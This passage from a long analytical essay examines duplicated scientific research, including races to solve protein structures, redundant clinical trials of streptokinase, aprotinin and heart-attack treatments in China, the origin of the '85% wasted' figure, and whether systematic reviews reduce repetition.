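Self-reports can also exaggerate the problem. In hindsight, almost any useful paper looks like one the scientist should have had from the start. Scientists also judge for themselves whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. In *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness*, a small 2011 survey, six respondents said they had been scooped. One had spent half a year on a project before another team published it. A second had seen similar results appear but could still publish. A third had presented work at a meeting and later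 saw attendees present it as their own, which is misconduct rather than independent duplication. Hagstrom's 63% could include all three kinds of case.

Keeping records during a study would reduce errors of memory. Glass and Norwood suggested telling scientists about a study in advance and asking them to note how they learned of the next 50 papers that mattered to their work. Researchers could record duplicated work in the same way, although the records would still omit any duplication they didn't notice.

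Scientists are the people most likely to notice when someone else has repeated their work. *How Well Do We Acknowledge Intellectual Debts?* (Kochen, 1987) reports a survey of university faculty in which complaints about papers that had failed to cite their earlier work were common. A missing citation doesn't prove duplication, because the later author may have known the earlier work and not cited it, or the two papers may have had little in common. But each complaint identifies two papers that someone else could compare.

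## Races to solve the same protein structure

Surveys of duplicated research depend on what scientists notice and remember. In structural biology, researchers can instead count duplication from dated records, because teams that solve the same protein structure deposit their results in a shared database.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find that shape, most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, expose them to X-rays and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern of spots. This can take many months or years. There is usually one right answer and most teams look for it in the same way, so two teams studying the same protein do much the same work.

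### How two dates reveal a race

Journals require authors to deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish it. The database records the date but normally keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, and even the journal's reviewers don't see the data. If no paper appears within a year, the database releases the structure anyway, so finished projects become visible even if they are never published.

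Hill and Stein looked for cases in which the losing team had deposited its structure before the winning team's became public. The losing team had finished without seeing the winning structure, so it would probably have been first if the other team had not existed. Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if at least half of their amino-acid sequences matched, and got similar results when they required a full match.

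One of these races was over a pair of linked proteins, one of which belongs to a family of enzymes that help clear toxins from the body.

| | University of California, Irvine | Leiden University |
|---|---|---|
| Collected X-ray data | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 |
| Deposited structure | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 |
| Structure became public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 |
| Journal | Science | Journal of Molecular Biology |
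| Citations in five years | 52 | 39 |

The Leiden team had its data seven months before the Irvine team but still lost the race. It learned of the Irvine paper while its own was under review, and added a note that the two teams' results were essentially identical. If Irvine's structure had become public on the day it was deposited, the Leiden team would have found out only a week before finishing. A useful warning would have had to come months earlier, while both teams were still building their models.

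Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, with one winner each and 1,668 losers in total. Together, the winners and losers make up the 5% of projects in late-stage races, so the 5% measures how often teams did the same work. People who cite an earlier version of the study give 2.9% instead, which probably counts only the losers, since the published paper also puts the chance of being scooped at 2.9%. The paper's 1,668 losers are 2.5% of all projects, so the 2.9% presumably comes from a slightly different sample.

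The rate of racing also depends on which structures are counted. Many deposits are follow-up work on proteins that someone has already solved, so nobody can race to be first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied only structures solved by X-ray crystallography. They found that races involved 3% of all structures in their sample, but 7% of those that were the first for their protein.

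### What the count leaves out

Some teams learned of a rival's structure after collecting their X-ray data but before depositing their own structure, and carried on. Hill and Stein found 1,778 of these early losers, compared with 979 late-stage losers for which they had similar records. If the same ratio holds for all projects, about 7% lost a race at one stage or the other. This estimate leaves out teams that quit when they saw the rival's structure and teams that never managed to grow a crystal, because teams that give up before depositing a structure don't appear in the database.

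The count also omits near-ties, in which the two structures became public less than two weeks apart or a journal printed the two papers together. These may be some of the clearest duplicates, but they have no obvious loser. In some of the races the count does include, the teams' work overlapped only in part. According to the *Online Appendix* (2024) by Hill and Stein, 16% of races involved both proteins with one component and proteins with several, so one team may have solved only a piece of what the other was working on.

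### What losing costs

Teams that lose a late-stage race still get much of the credit. Of the winning projects, 88% led to a publication, and the rate for losing projects was 2.6 percentage points lower. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers over five years, or about 44% of the pair's total. Economic models of such races have often assumed that the loser gets nothing.

Losing the race itself seems to cause most of these differences. Winners were somewhat more likely to work at a top-50 university (28%, against 22% of losers), but adjusting for such characteristics hardly changed the results. The estimated penalties may be slightly too low, because Hill and Stein count the team whose structure became public first as the winner, and that team didn't always publish its paper first. It did so in 83% of the 99 races for which they had both publication dates.

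Losing papers are cited less mostly because of where they are published. When both teams published in ranked journals, the losing paper received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Leading journals seem to rarely accept a paper once a rival has published. Of the losing papers in journals such as Science, Nature and Cell, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out, and about 60% had already been accepted.

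Losing teams whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those about eight months behind had a penalty of around 50%. But slow teams may differ from fast ones in other ways that affect citations. Reputation can also matter more than being first. When a lesser-known team beat a well-known one, the lesser-known team received only 46% of the pair's citations.

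Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. Those who kept publishing did not produce noticeably fewer papers. The citation gap is harder to interpret because part of it probably comes from scientists who stopped publishing altogether, who count as receiving no citations.

Structural biologists expect losing a race to be much worse than it is. In a 2019 survey, 822 respondents put the chance of being scooped at 27%, when the actual rate was 3%. They expected a losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations and thought they would have a 67% chance of publishing it, although 85% of losing projects led to a publication.

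The fairest comparison is with races that resemble the survey's scenario, in which a rival publishes in a top journal soon after the project is finished. In those races, the chance of being scooped was 8% and the citation penalty was about 14%. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about 1% of a paper's citations, while the scientists' estimates imply about 16%. Some scientists may have been thinking of related papers that the database would not count as the same structure. Only 9% of the scientists invited took part, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply.

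These fears may be one reason for the field's secrecy. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never share their findings before a journal publishes them.

### Teams that learned of a rival before finishing

The early losers had a chance to change their plans. On average, they had held their X-ray data for 1.6 years when the rival's structure became public. They then took another 2.1 years to release their own, whereas teams that had already deposited took about four months. (The database's one-year limit would have forced those teams to release soon anyway.)

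The early losers used the time to make their papers different. They were more likely than late losers to include several structures, and their titles used the word "structure" less often and "function", "mechanism" or "analysis" more often. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to use molecular replacement, a technique that takes a known structure as the starting point for a new model. Some had probably used the winner's structure to finish their own.

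These teams did not lose all 1.6 years, because their data still went into a paper, often a broader one, and the rival's result made the remaining work easier. But their papers received 28% fewer citations than the winners'. Teams that abandoned their projects may have lost much more, but the database has no record of them. For his British survey, Martyn assumed that duplicated work lost 10% of a project's cost, though he thought the loss could reach 100%. The evidence can't show where the typical loss falls in that range.

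### Rushing the most promising proteins

Racing can also cause duplication later, if the winner does poor work that someone else has to repeat. Hill and Stein model this as a choice about how long to spend on a project. A scientist who spends time m on it can expect a reward of

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πw + (1 − π)s]

Here P is the project's potential, the credit a perfect version would earn, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but by less and less. The chance of finishing first is π, and w and s are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. The term e^(−rm) reduces the value of later rewards.

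Spending longer raises Q but lowers π. If w and s were equal, the chance of winning would not matter and nobody would need to rush. P multiplies the whole expression, so it does not directly change the best amount of time to spend. It matters because promising projects attract more rivals, who lower everyone's chance of finishing first.

How much scientists rush depends partly on how large they think the penalty for losing a race is. Suppose another month of work would cut a team's chance of winning from 60% to 50%. If the loser gets 79 citations for every 100 the winner gets, as in the data, the extra month lowers the team's expected citations by about 2%. If the loser gets only 41, as the surveyed scientists believed, it lowers them by about 8%. A team that overestimates the penalty might therefore skip a month of checking that would have been worthwhile.

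To test the model, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract from facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them about two and a half months faster, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index. The index measures how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed structure fits them and how many of its bond angles are implausible, so it does not depend on how important the protein is.

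Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve, but adjusting for their size changed the results very little. A stronger test compares other teams with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to solve a wide range of proteins for others to build on. These groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but by much less. The difference suggests that competition lowered the quality of the most promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that any unmeasured difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, which is uncertain because the structural-genomics groups mostly solved smaller proteins.

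Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some were told that a rival was unlikely, and others that one was very likely. The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields, including ecology and social psychology, also said they would finish sooner if they had a rival.

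Later teams closed about 75% of the quality gap, but the best version of a structure appeared an average of 4.1 years after the original. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Hill and Stein count between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures, depending on how a repeat is defined. At $120,000 each, these cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

Racing can't be responsible for all the repeats. Some teams solve a protein again to see it with another molecule attached, and others would have improved an old structure even if the first team hadn't rushed. But if racing caused even a tenth of the repeats in the narrowest count, those repeats cost more than all 1,668 late-stage losing projects, which would have cost about $200 million at the same price per project.

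### Does credit for priority attract too many teams?

Economists have long argued that races draw in more teams than society needs. Hill and Stein cite Glenn Loury (1979), Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston (1986), and Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani (2021). A team deciding whether to enter considers its own chance of winning but not how much its entry lowers the chances of other teams, which would have found the answer without it.

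Scherer's funding problem can show the size of the effect. As before, each team has a 30% chance of success and the answer is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, so a funder should pay for four teams. In the table, teams instead decide for themselves whether to try, and one successful team, chosen at random, wins a prize equal to the full value of the answer. Amounts are multiples of the cost of one attempt.

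| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected prize per team | Value to society after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 96% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.97 | −0.3 |

Teams keep entering as long as the expected prize exceeds their costs, so nine enter. The five extra teams raise the chance of an answer by 20 percentage points but use up most of the answer's value. Splitting the same prize between the first and second teams would not help, because the average team would still expect the same amount.

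Nobody has shown that structural biology is this crowded. Promising proteins attract more rivals, but even among the most promising, only a little over 10% were in a late-stage race. The data are inconclusive, though, because crowding would be greatest while teams are trying to grow crystals, and teams that fail at that stage deposit no structure.

Defenders of races argue that competition makes people work harder and publish sooner. The promising structures did arrive faster, which helps researchers who need only a rough idea of how a protein works. Drug designers need more detail, and about 35% of the structures from competing teams fell short of a common threshold for that purpose. Drug designers are worse off getting a usable structure two months earlier if a better one then takes another four years.

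A race can also provide an independent check. The Leiden team, for example, used magnetic resonance as well as crystallography and reached the same answer as the Irvine team. Most races provide a weaker check, because both teams use crystallography and may both be rushing. Readers can judge much of a structure's quality from its published scores, so an exact repeat is worth less in structural biology than in the social sciences, where about half of the claims tested failed to replicate.

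Structural biologists once had an informal custom that kept the benefits of competition while avoiding much of the duplication. Several teams could try to crystallise a protein, but once one announced that it had crystals, the others usually left that team to finish the structure. This makes sense if most of the uncertainty is in growing the crystals, since rivals add little once someone has succeeded. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

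### Protecting papers that come second

Some journals have tried to reduce the harm to researchers who lose these races. In *The importance of being second* (2018), the PLOS Biology Staff Editors announced that they would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. Under PLOS's *Complementary Research* policy, editors won't reject a paper for lack of novelty if a similar one is published after it is submitted, or was published up to six months before. The policy also applies when the similar work is a preprint. PLOS's *research revealed* (2022) says that all PLOS journals now offer this protection.

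Kim and Corn (2018) describe an early case. Corn had just received an encouraging reply from an editor at PLOS Biology when Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea published much the same conclusions. The two teams had used different cells and different guide RNAs, the molecules that direct a gene-editing enzyme to its target. Corn assumed his team's work would go unpublished, but then the editor mentioned the new policy.

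The journal eLife offers similar protection. Marder (2017) reported in *Scientific Publishing* that more laboratories were submitting related papers to eLife together instead of competing. Joint submission removes the reason to rush at the end, but both teams have still done the work.

A six-month limit mainly helps teams that had nearly finished. The early losers in structural biology took about two years to release their own structures, so most would have missed it. A longer limit would help them, but it could encourage copying. Once an answer is public, a second team can reach it more easily, and an editor may be unable to tell whether that team would have found it alone. The Protein Data Bank's deposit dates solve this problem for structures, because a team that deposited before its rival's release can't have copied the result from the database.

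Protecting the team that finishes second could also increase duplication. If a journal gives that team more credit without taking any from the first, entering a crowded field becomes more attractive, even though teams have less reason to rush.

There is little evidence on what these policies have achieved. PLOS reports that its editors found the scooped papers thorough and of high quality, but editors' impressions can't show whether scientists have become less secretive or more careful. The small citation gap between winners and losers in the same journal suggests that protection could remove much of the penalty for being scooped, if enough leading journals adopted it. A better test would use deposit dates to check whether teams studying promising proteins now spend longer on their models than similar teams did before 2017, as they should if the policies work.

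## Clinical trials of questions already settled

Medical researchers have sometimes started trials years after the answer was published. They could have looked it up, unlike a structural biologist who loses a race because the database kept the rival's structure hidden. Such trials waste money and can harm patients. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned by chance to the treatment or to a control group, which often gets a placebo or no treatment. If doctors already know that the treatment works, the control patients go without it for no good reason.

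### Dating the answer

Before calling a trial redundant, one needs a date on which its question was settled. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, showed how to find one. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials. A cumulative meta-analysis adds the trials in the order they appeared and recalculates the pooled result each time. In the simplest version, each trial has an estimated effect y with a standard error s, and gets a weight w = 1/s², so that precise trials count for more. The pooled estimate is

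Σwy / Σw, with a standard error of 1/√Σw

Each new trial adds to the total weight, so the standard error shrinks. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The question counts as answered once that interval excludes "no effect" and continues to exclude it as more trials are added.

Lau and colleagues' main example was streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause most heart attacks. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.74 for death (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92), meaning that the odds of dying were 26% lower with the drug. The next 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate.

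Two trials, the Italian GISSI (11,712 patients) and the international ISIS-2 (17,187), enrolled 84% of those later patients. The other 23 trials enrolled 5,643 in total. Whether streptokinase is a case of huge waste therefore depends mostly on whether GISSI and ISIS-2 were needed.

### Were the two large trials needed?

Checking a pooled result after every trial raises the risk of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, ten equally spaced checks at the usual 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Lau and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the result to stay significant as later trials were added, but researchers in 1973 could not have applied that test because they did not have the results of the next 25 trials.

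Some early findings weaken as more studies are done. *Accumulating Research* (2014) collects cumulative meta-analyses, many of which stayed stable, though a few changed. For example, studies conducted before 2000 suggested that the choice between a nail and a plate for a broken upper arm affected how often surgeons had to operate again. In later studies, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

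Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, applied a stricter rule to the streptokinase trials. They calculated that a reliable answer would take 8,597 patients, allowing for differences between the trials. Until that many patients have enrolled, the pooled result has to be more extreme than usual to count as conclusive. Under a common rule of this kind, it must lie at least about 1.96/√f standard errors from "no effect", where f is the fraction of the required patients enrolled so far. In 1973, f was 28%, so the threshold was about 3.7 standard errors, but the eight trials' pooled result reached only about 2.7.

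Boesen and Gluud calculate that the evidence became conclusive in 1985, when a trial called ISAM ended. GISSI had started in 1984, and ISIS-2 started before ISAM was published. They also doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts against clots, while others used a placebo, glucose or nothing. The largest trials counted deaths over anything from three weeks to six months. Before GISSI and ISIS-2, only ISAM had been large, blinded and placebo-controlled, so Boesen and Gluud consider both later trials justified. They work at the unit that developed their statistical method, but their criticism of the early trials' quality does not depend on that method.

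The early trials did not convince doctors either. Egger and Davey Smith (1995, *Misleading meta-analysis*) point out that clot-dissolving treatment was not widely recommended until GISSI and ISIS-2 had confirmed the benefit. The ISIS-2 investigators had pooled the earlier trials in 1985 and concluded that such drugs saved lives, but still thought a large trial was necessary. The doctors' caution was reasonable, because small trials also suggested that magnesium prevented deaths after a heart attack, but a trial of about 58,000 patients later found no benefit.

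For a decade after 1973, researchers kept running trials that were too small to be persuasive. These small trials are better examples of waste than GISSI and ISIS-2, which changed how doctors treated heart attacks. One large trial in the mid-1970s might have brought the drug into general use ten years sooner.

### Aprotinin after the twelfth trial

In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues did a similar analysis of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug surgeons used to limit bleeding. By the twelfth trial, published in June 1992, the pooled odds of needing a transfusion were about 75% lower with aprotinin, and the 52 later trials barely changed that figure. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to earlier trials, since the median report cited only 20% of them. The largest trial had 1,784 patients, compared with a median of 64, but only 7 of 44 later reports cited it.

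*The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* (Rosén, 2009) classified that study as observational, and the study's senior author later agreed that it did not meet modern standards for randomisation.

The small trials also left open whether aprotinin was safe. From 2006, several large observational studies linked it to more deaths. In one study of 78,199 patients, the odds ratio for death was 1.64. But surgeons tended to choose aprotinin for patients at high risk of bleeding, who might have been more likely to die anyway. To address this, a randomised trial called BART compared aprotinin with two older drugs, tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid, in high-risk heart surgery. In *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery*, Fergusson, Hébert and colleagues (2008) reported that 6.0% of the aprotinin patients died within 30 days, against 3.9%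 and 4.0% in the other two groups. The investigators stopped the trial early, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

A trial needs about 1,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 4% to 6%. Rosén examined 51 randomised trials whose deaths a 2007 review had pooled, and found that most had fewer than 100 patients. Only seven were designed to study deaths, and most did not report how long they had followed their patients. David Henry, the review's lead author, replied that reviews exist partly to pool events too rare for any one trial to study, but agreed that small trials may have under-reported deaths. Without the study that was not properly randomised, the pooled risk of death was 1.02 times that in the control groups, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.47, so the true effect could have been a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

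The small trials also compared aprotinin with placebo, while BART compared it with older drugs. Most surgeons were choosing between aprotinin and another drug, and a placebo trial couldn't show which was safer. When Henry's team updated its review, it found no increase in deaths with aprotinin compared with placebo, but a higher risk of death than with the older drugs.

A trial can therefore be redundant only for a particular outcome and comparison. After 1992, another placebo-controlled trial of aprotinin was redundant if it measured transfusions, but a large comparison with tranexamic acid that measured deaths was not. This distinction does little to justify the 52 later trials, because they were too small to answer the safety question. Fifty-two trials of the median size would have had about 3,300 patients in total, nearly the 3,800 needed for one trial to compare deaths adequately between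 two drugs. Knowing what was settled led the planners of BART to a more useful question. Henry says that the earlier meta-analyses helped to shape the trial, and two of his co-authors helped to plan it.

Aprotinin's safety remained disputed after BART. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency called the trial's results unreliable, partly because the groups had received blood-thinning drugs unevenly and the first analysis had excluded some patients. It recommended allowing aprotinin again for patients having only heart bypass surgery who were at high risk of major blood loss. BART's investigators reject these criticisms. In *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk*, Meybohm, Herrmann and colleagues (2013) pooled data on more than 30,000 patients and found signs of extra deaths among patients at low and intermediate risk, but not among high-risk patients, the group BART had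 studied. According to *Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic Surgery* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether withdrawing the drug was right. Another large trial of its safety would not be redundant, even after more than 60 trials of the drug.

### Heart-attack trials in mainland China

A trial is easier to call redundant when official guidelines already recommend the treatment. In *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for such trials among patients with a severe type of heart attack that shows up as a distinctive change on an electrocardiogram. They searched for trials that compared a placebo or no treatment with any of four treatments that guidelines in both China and the United States strongly recommend: reopening the blocked artery, drugs such as clopidogrel that stop platelets from clumping, statins, and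 anticoagulants.

They counted a trial as redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after a national guideline had first recommended the treatment. The year gave researchers time to learn of the guideline and stop recruiting. For China, the cut-off was April 2008 for statins and August 2011 for the other three treatments.

Of 983 trials in mainland China, 775 (79%) were redundant, and 631 of those started recruiting after the cut-off date. A cumulative meta-analysis would have set an earlier cut-off for most of the treatments, so even more trials would have counted as redundant. For example, it dated the benefit of reopening the artery to 1996.

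None of the five American trials was redundant. Five trials are too few for a useful comparison of percentages, but Jia and colleagues found no American trials of this kind from 1995 onward. The 79% rate does not apply to Chinese trials in general, because the search covered only treatments that had become routine. An earlier study by Jia's group suggests that the problem extends beyond this type of heart attack. It found more than 2,000 redundant statin trials in patients with coronary artery disease in mainland China between 2008 and 2019.

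To estimate the harm, Jia and colleagues compared death rates in the treated and control groups of each redundant trial. They attributed the difference to the missing treatment and multiplied it by the number of control patients. For example, if 10% of control patients and 4% of treated patients died in a trial with 50 controls, they would estimate three avoidable deaths. For trials that began before the cut-off, they counted only the share of deaths that would have fallen after it. The estimate covers only the 18,819 control patients in the 390 trials, out of 775, that reported deaths or other serious heart problems.

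| Treatment withheld | Control patients | Estimated avoidable deaths | Per 100 control patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening the artery | 9,714 | 617 | 6.4 |
| Drugs against platelet clumping | 5,379 | 253 | 4.7 |
| Statins | 3,039 | 159 | 5.2 |
| Anticoagulants | 687 | 62 | 9.0 |
| All four | 18,819 | 1,091 | 5.8 |

The confidence interval for the total runs from 1,014 to 1,165 deaths, but it covers only chance variation and assumes that the trial reports are accurate, which there are good reasons to doubt. In nearly all of the 390 trials, doctors and patients knew who was receiving the treatment. All 775 redundant trials concluded that the treatment worked, although they averaged only 46 patients, and trials that small should often miss a real benefit by chance. Some reports also shared similar wording and structure. Jia and colleagues say this may mean that individual researchers or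 commercial essay mills made up some of the trials, but they did not investigate further. Fabricated trials waste readers' time, but they should not count toward the deaths because no patients in them were deprived of treatment.

Some of the effects also look too large. COMMIT, a blinded trial of clopidogrel in nearly 46,000 Chinese heart-attack patients, found in 2005 that 7.5% died with the drug and 8.1% without it. The difference is 0.6 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 4.7 in the table. COMMIT followed patients for only about two weeks on average, which might explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

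The estimate also assumes that control patients would have received the treatment if they had not joined a trial. Some may have been unable to afford it, or their hospital may not have had it. On the other hand, the total leaves out any harm in the 385 trials that reported no deaths or heart problems. The true number might be much lower or somewhat higher than 1,091, so the figure suggests only that the harm could be serious.

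There is much stronger evidence that the trials served little scientific purpose. China's 2019 guideline for these heart attacks cited none of them. Only 16% reported approval from an ethics committee, and none appeared in a trial register, where other researchers could have learned of them in advance. Jia and colleagues think the main cause may be that hospital doctors in mainland China need publications to be promoted. If so, the doctors had a reason to run a trial even if they already knew the answer, and a better literature search would not have stopped them.

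### How many earlier trials do researchers cite?

Researchers outside China also neglect earlier work. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) checked how many of its predecessors each of 1,523 trials, pooled in 227 meta-analyses, had cited. The median trial cited 21% of them. The cited trials contained only 24% of the earlier patients, so larger trials were not much more likely to be cited. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 46% cited one or none. The median number cited was two regardless of how many predecessors a trial had, and some had as many as 58, according to Science News' *Citation amnesia*.

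Researchers who don't cite earlier trials may still have known about them. They may have considered those trials when planning their own but left them out of the report, or cited one good systematic review in place of dozens of trials. Not all of the later trials were redundant, either, because it may take several to settle a question. But when a report cites two earlier trials and should cite 20, readers can't tell how much the new trial adds.

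Trials have since become more likely to cite earlier reviews. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,003 trials published at least two years after a relevant review from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews. The share citing any systematic review rose from 36% in 2007–08 to 72% in 2020–21, though the last figure comes from only 102 trials. Industry-funded trials cited reviews less often than trials with other funders (45% against 64%). Trials in journals that explicitly required such a citation were only slightly more likely to include one than trials in journals with no rule (61% against 56%), and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Even a trial that cites a review may repeat a question the review had answered, as some trials of tranexamic acid may have done.

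Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of all medical research that is redundant. Lund and colleagues found 69 studies of the problem published up to 2021. Of these, 34 measured redundancy and 42 examined whether researchers had made proper use of earlier work (seven did both). Almost all concerned treatments; five looked at research on prevention and one at research on diagnosis. Only one asked researchers how they used reviews when planning a study. Only two of the 69 reported no problem, which may mean that redundancy is widespread or that studies finding none are less likely to be published. Cumulative meta-analyses need several trials of the same treatment, so they leave out questions that researchers have studied only once.

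### Where the 85% figure comes from

Instead of a redundancy rate, people often quote the claim that 85% of medical research is wasted. It comes from Chalmers and Glasziou's *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (2009). In *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?* (2016), they recalled that they too had first reacted to the number with disbelief. It implied that $170 billion of the about $200 billion spent worldwide on health research each year was wasted.

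In a later post for the BMJ, Glasziou and Chalmers described four stages at which research can go to waste: choosing the question, designing the study, publishing it and reporting it in a usable form. They estimated that about half of the research is lost at each of the last three stages. Of 100 studies, 50 would have a sound design, 25 of those would be published, and about 12 of those would have a usable report. The total loss is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, which they rounded down to 85%.

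Multiplying the three 50% figures assumes that failures at each stage are independent. If the badly designed studies are also the ones that go unpublished or are poorly reported, the total could be much closer to 50%. The calculation also treats a study with an avoidable flaw as worthless, when many such studies still provide some information. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because, as Macleod and colleagues (2014) noted, it ignored inefficient regulation and management of research.

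The calculation behind the 85% figure leaves out the first stage, the choice of question, where most unnecessary repetition belongs. The figure therefore includes repetition only when it counts as a design flaw, for example because the researchers planned a study without consulting earlier ones. *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search* (Rosengaard, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) divides research waste into five kinds, and unnecessary duplication is only part of one.

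The 85% figure could stay the same even if duplication rose or fell sharply. In this calculation, a well-designed, published and clearly reported trial would count as useful even if it were the sixty-fourth to show that aprotinin reduces transfusions, while an unpublished original study would count as waste.

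## What systematic reviews did to later research

Two groups of researchers have tested whether a good systematic review stops others from repeating settled questions. One followed what happened after a review of ways to make an anaesthetic injection less painful, and the other studied trials of a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. In both cases, new trials became more frequent, even though most of the later trials cited a review. If researchers were repeating settled questions because they didn't know about earlier trials, the reviews should have stopped them.

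### An agenda that few trials followed

Propofol, a common anaesthetic, often hurts as it enters the vein. By 2000 researchers had run 56 trials of ways to prevent the pain. A systematic review that year, known as the Picard review, pooled their results and ended with a research agenda. It questioned the need to look for another painkiller and recommended that new trials either compare treatments with the most effective known method or include children.

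*Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) summarises a 2014 study of the review's influence by Habre and colleagues. Researchers had run 136 new trials, and the median number published each year had risen from 2.5 before the review to 12 after it. Most of these researchers knew of the review, since 73% of the new trials cited it. But only 49 trials (36%) counted as clinically relevant, which meant following either of the review's recommendations. So at least 37% of the new trials, or about 50, cited the review without following either recommendation.

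More of the new trials than of the earlier ones had adequate blinding, meaning that patients and assessors did not know who had received which treatment. More also compared a new method with the best existing one, although such comparisons remained uncommon. The review may have contributed to these improvements, but trial methods could have been getting better anyway.

The same problem affects the rise from 2.5 trials a year to 12. Nobody knows how many trials there would have been without the review. Suppose that research on similar but unreviewed problems in anaesthesia grew sixfold over the same years. At that rate, propofol trials would have reached 15 a year, so the review might have prevented a fifth of them. If research on those problems had only doubled, the review might have encouraged more trials, perhaps by showing researchers which drugs nobody had tried. A before-and-after count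 can't distinguish these possibilities. The count also includes trials published soon after the review that had probably started before it came out.

The count does show that repetition continued after the review. One likely reason is that the trials it discouraged were much easier to run than those it recommended. *Prevention of pain on injection of propofol* (Jalota, Kalira and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the subject again and pooled 177 trials with 25,250 patients. About 60% of patients in the control groups felt pain, according to a summary by the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If a new drug halves that rate, a trial needs only about 40 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

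A trial against the best known drug treatment has to be much larger than one against a placebo. Jalota and colleagues found that the local anaesthetic lidocaine, given while the blood flow in the vein is briefly blocked, cut the risk of pain by 71%, which would leave about 17% of patients in pain. A trial would need about 370 patients in each group to have the same 80% chance of showing that a new drug reduces this to 10%. An anaesthetist who wants a publication can get one far more easily by comparing the new drug with a placebo.

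### Tranexamic acid and doubts about other patients

Tranexamic acid reduces bleeding by slowing the breakdown of blood clots. In *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, Ker and Roberts (2015) examined 126 trials that compared the drug with a placebo or no treatment and recorded how many patients needed a transfusion. The median trial had 79 patients, and 95% of the trials were single-centre.

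Of the 118 trials reported as journal articles, 110 appeared at least a year after a systematic review became available, and 68 of those (62%) cited one. Ker and Roberts then read the reports to see why the researchers had started another trial.

| Reason given for the trial | Share of 118 reports |
|---|---|
| Doubt that earlier results applied to other patients | 60% |
| A different question, usually about dose or timing | 26% |
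| Confirming earlier results | 4% |
| Apparent unawareness of earlier research | 4% |
| Unclear | 3% |

Researchers can reasonably doubt whether results from one type of surgery apply to another. Ker and Roberts argue that they should ask whether there is a biological reason for the drug to work differently in, for example, orthopaedic and urological surgery. If there isn't, a trial in each type of surgery adds little. But the size of the benefit depends on how much patients bleed. If the drug lowers the risk of transfusion by about a third, it spares 13 in every 100 patients a transfusion when 40 would otherwise need one, but fewer than two when only five would. In the second group, even a small risk of harmful clots could outweigh the benefit.

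Small trials that count transfusions can't settle whether tranexamic acid affects the risk of clots or death. In *Effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding* (2012), Ker and colleagues had already concluded that more trials of the drug's effect on transfusion were unlikely to add useful information, while its effects on clots and deaths remained uncertain. The pooled risk of death was 39% lower with the drug. But in the trials that had properly concealed which group the next patient would join, the result was consistent with anything from a 67% reduction to a 34% increase.

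The timing of the trials also casts some doubt on the researchers' explanation. Although research spread from heart surgery to other operations, heart surgery trials became more frequent as the evidence in that field grew stronger. Researchers with doubts about other operations should have studied those instead. Some may have been interested in particular groups of heart patients. Others may have chosen the topic because, as Ker and Roberts note, these trials are fairly easy to run and likely to find a benefit.

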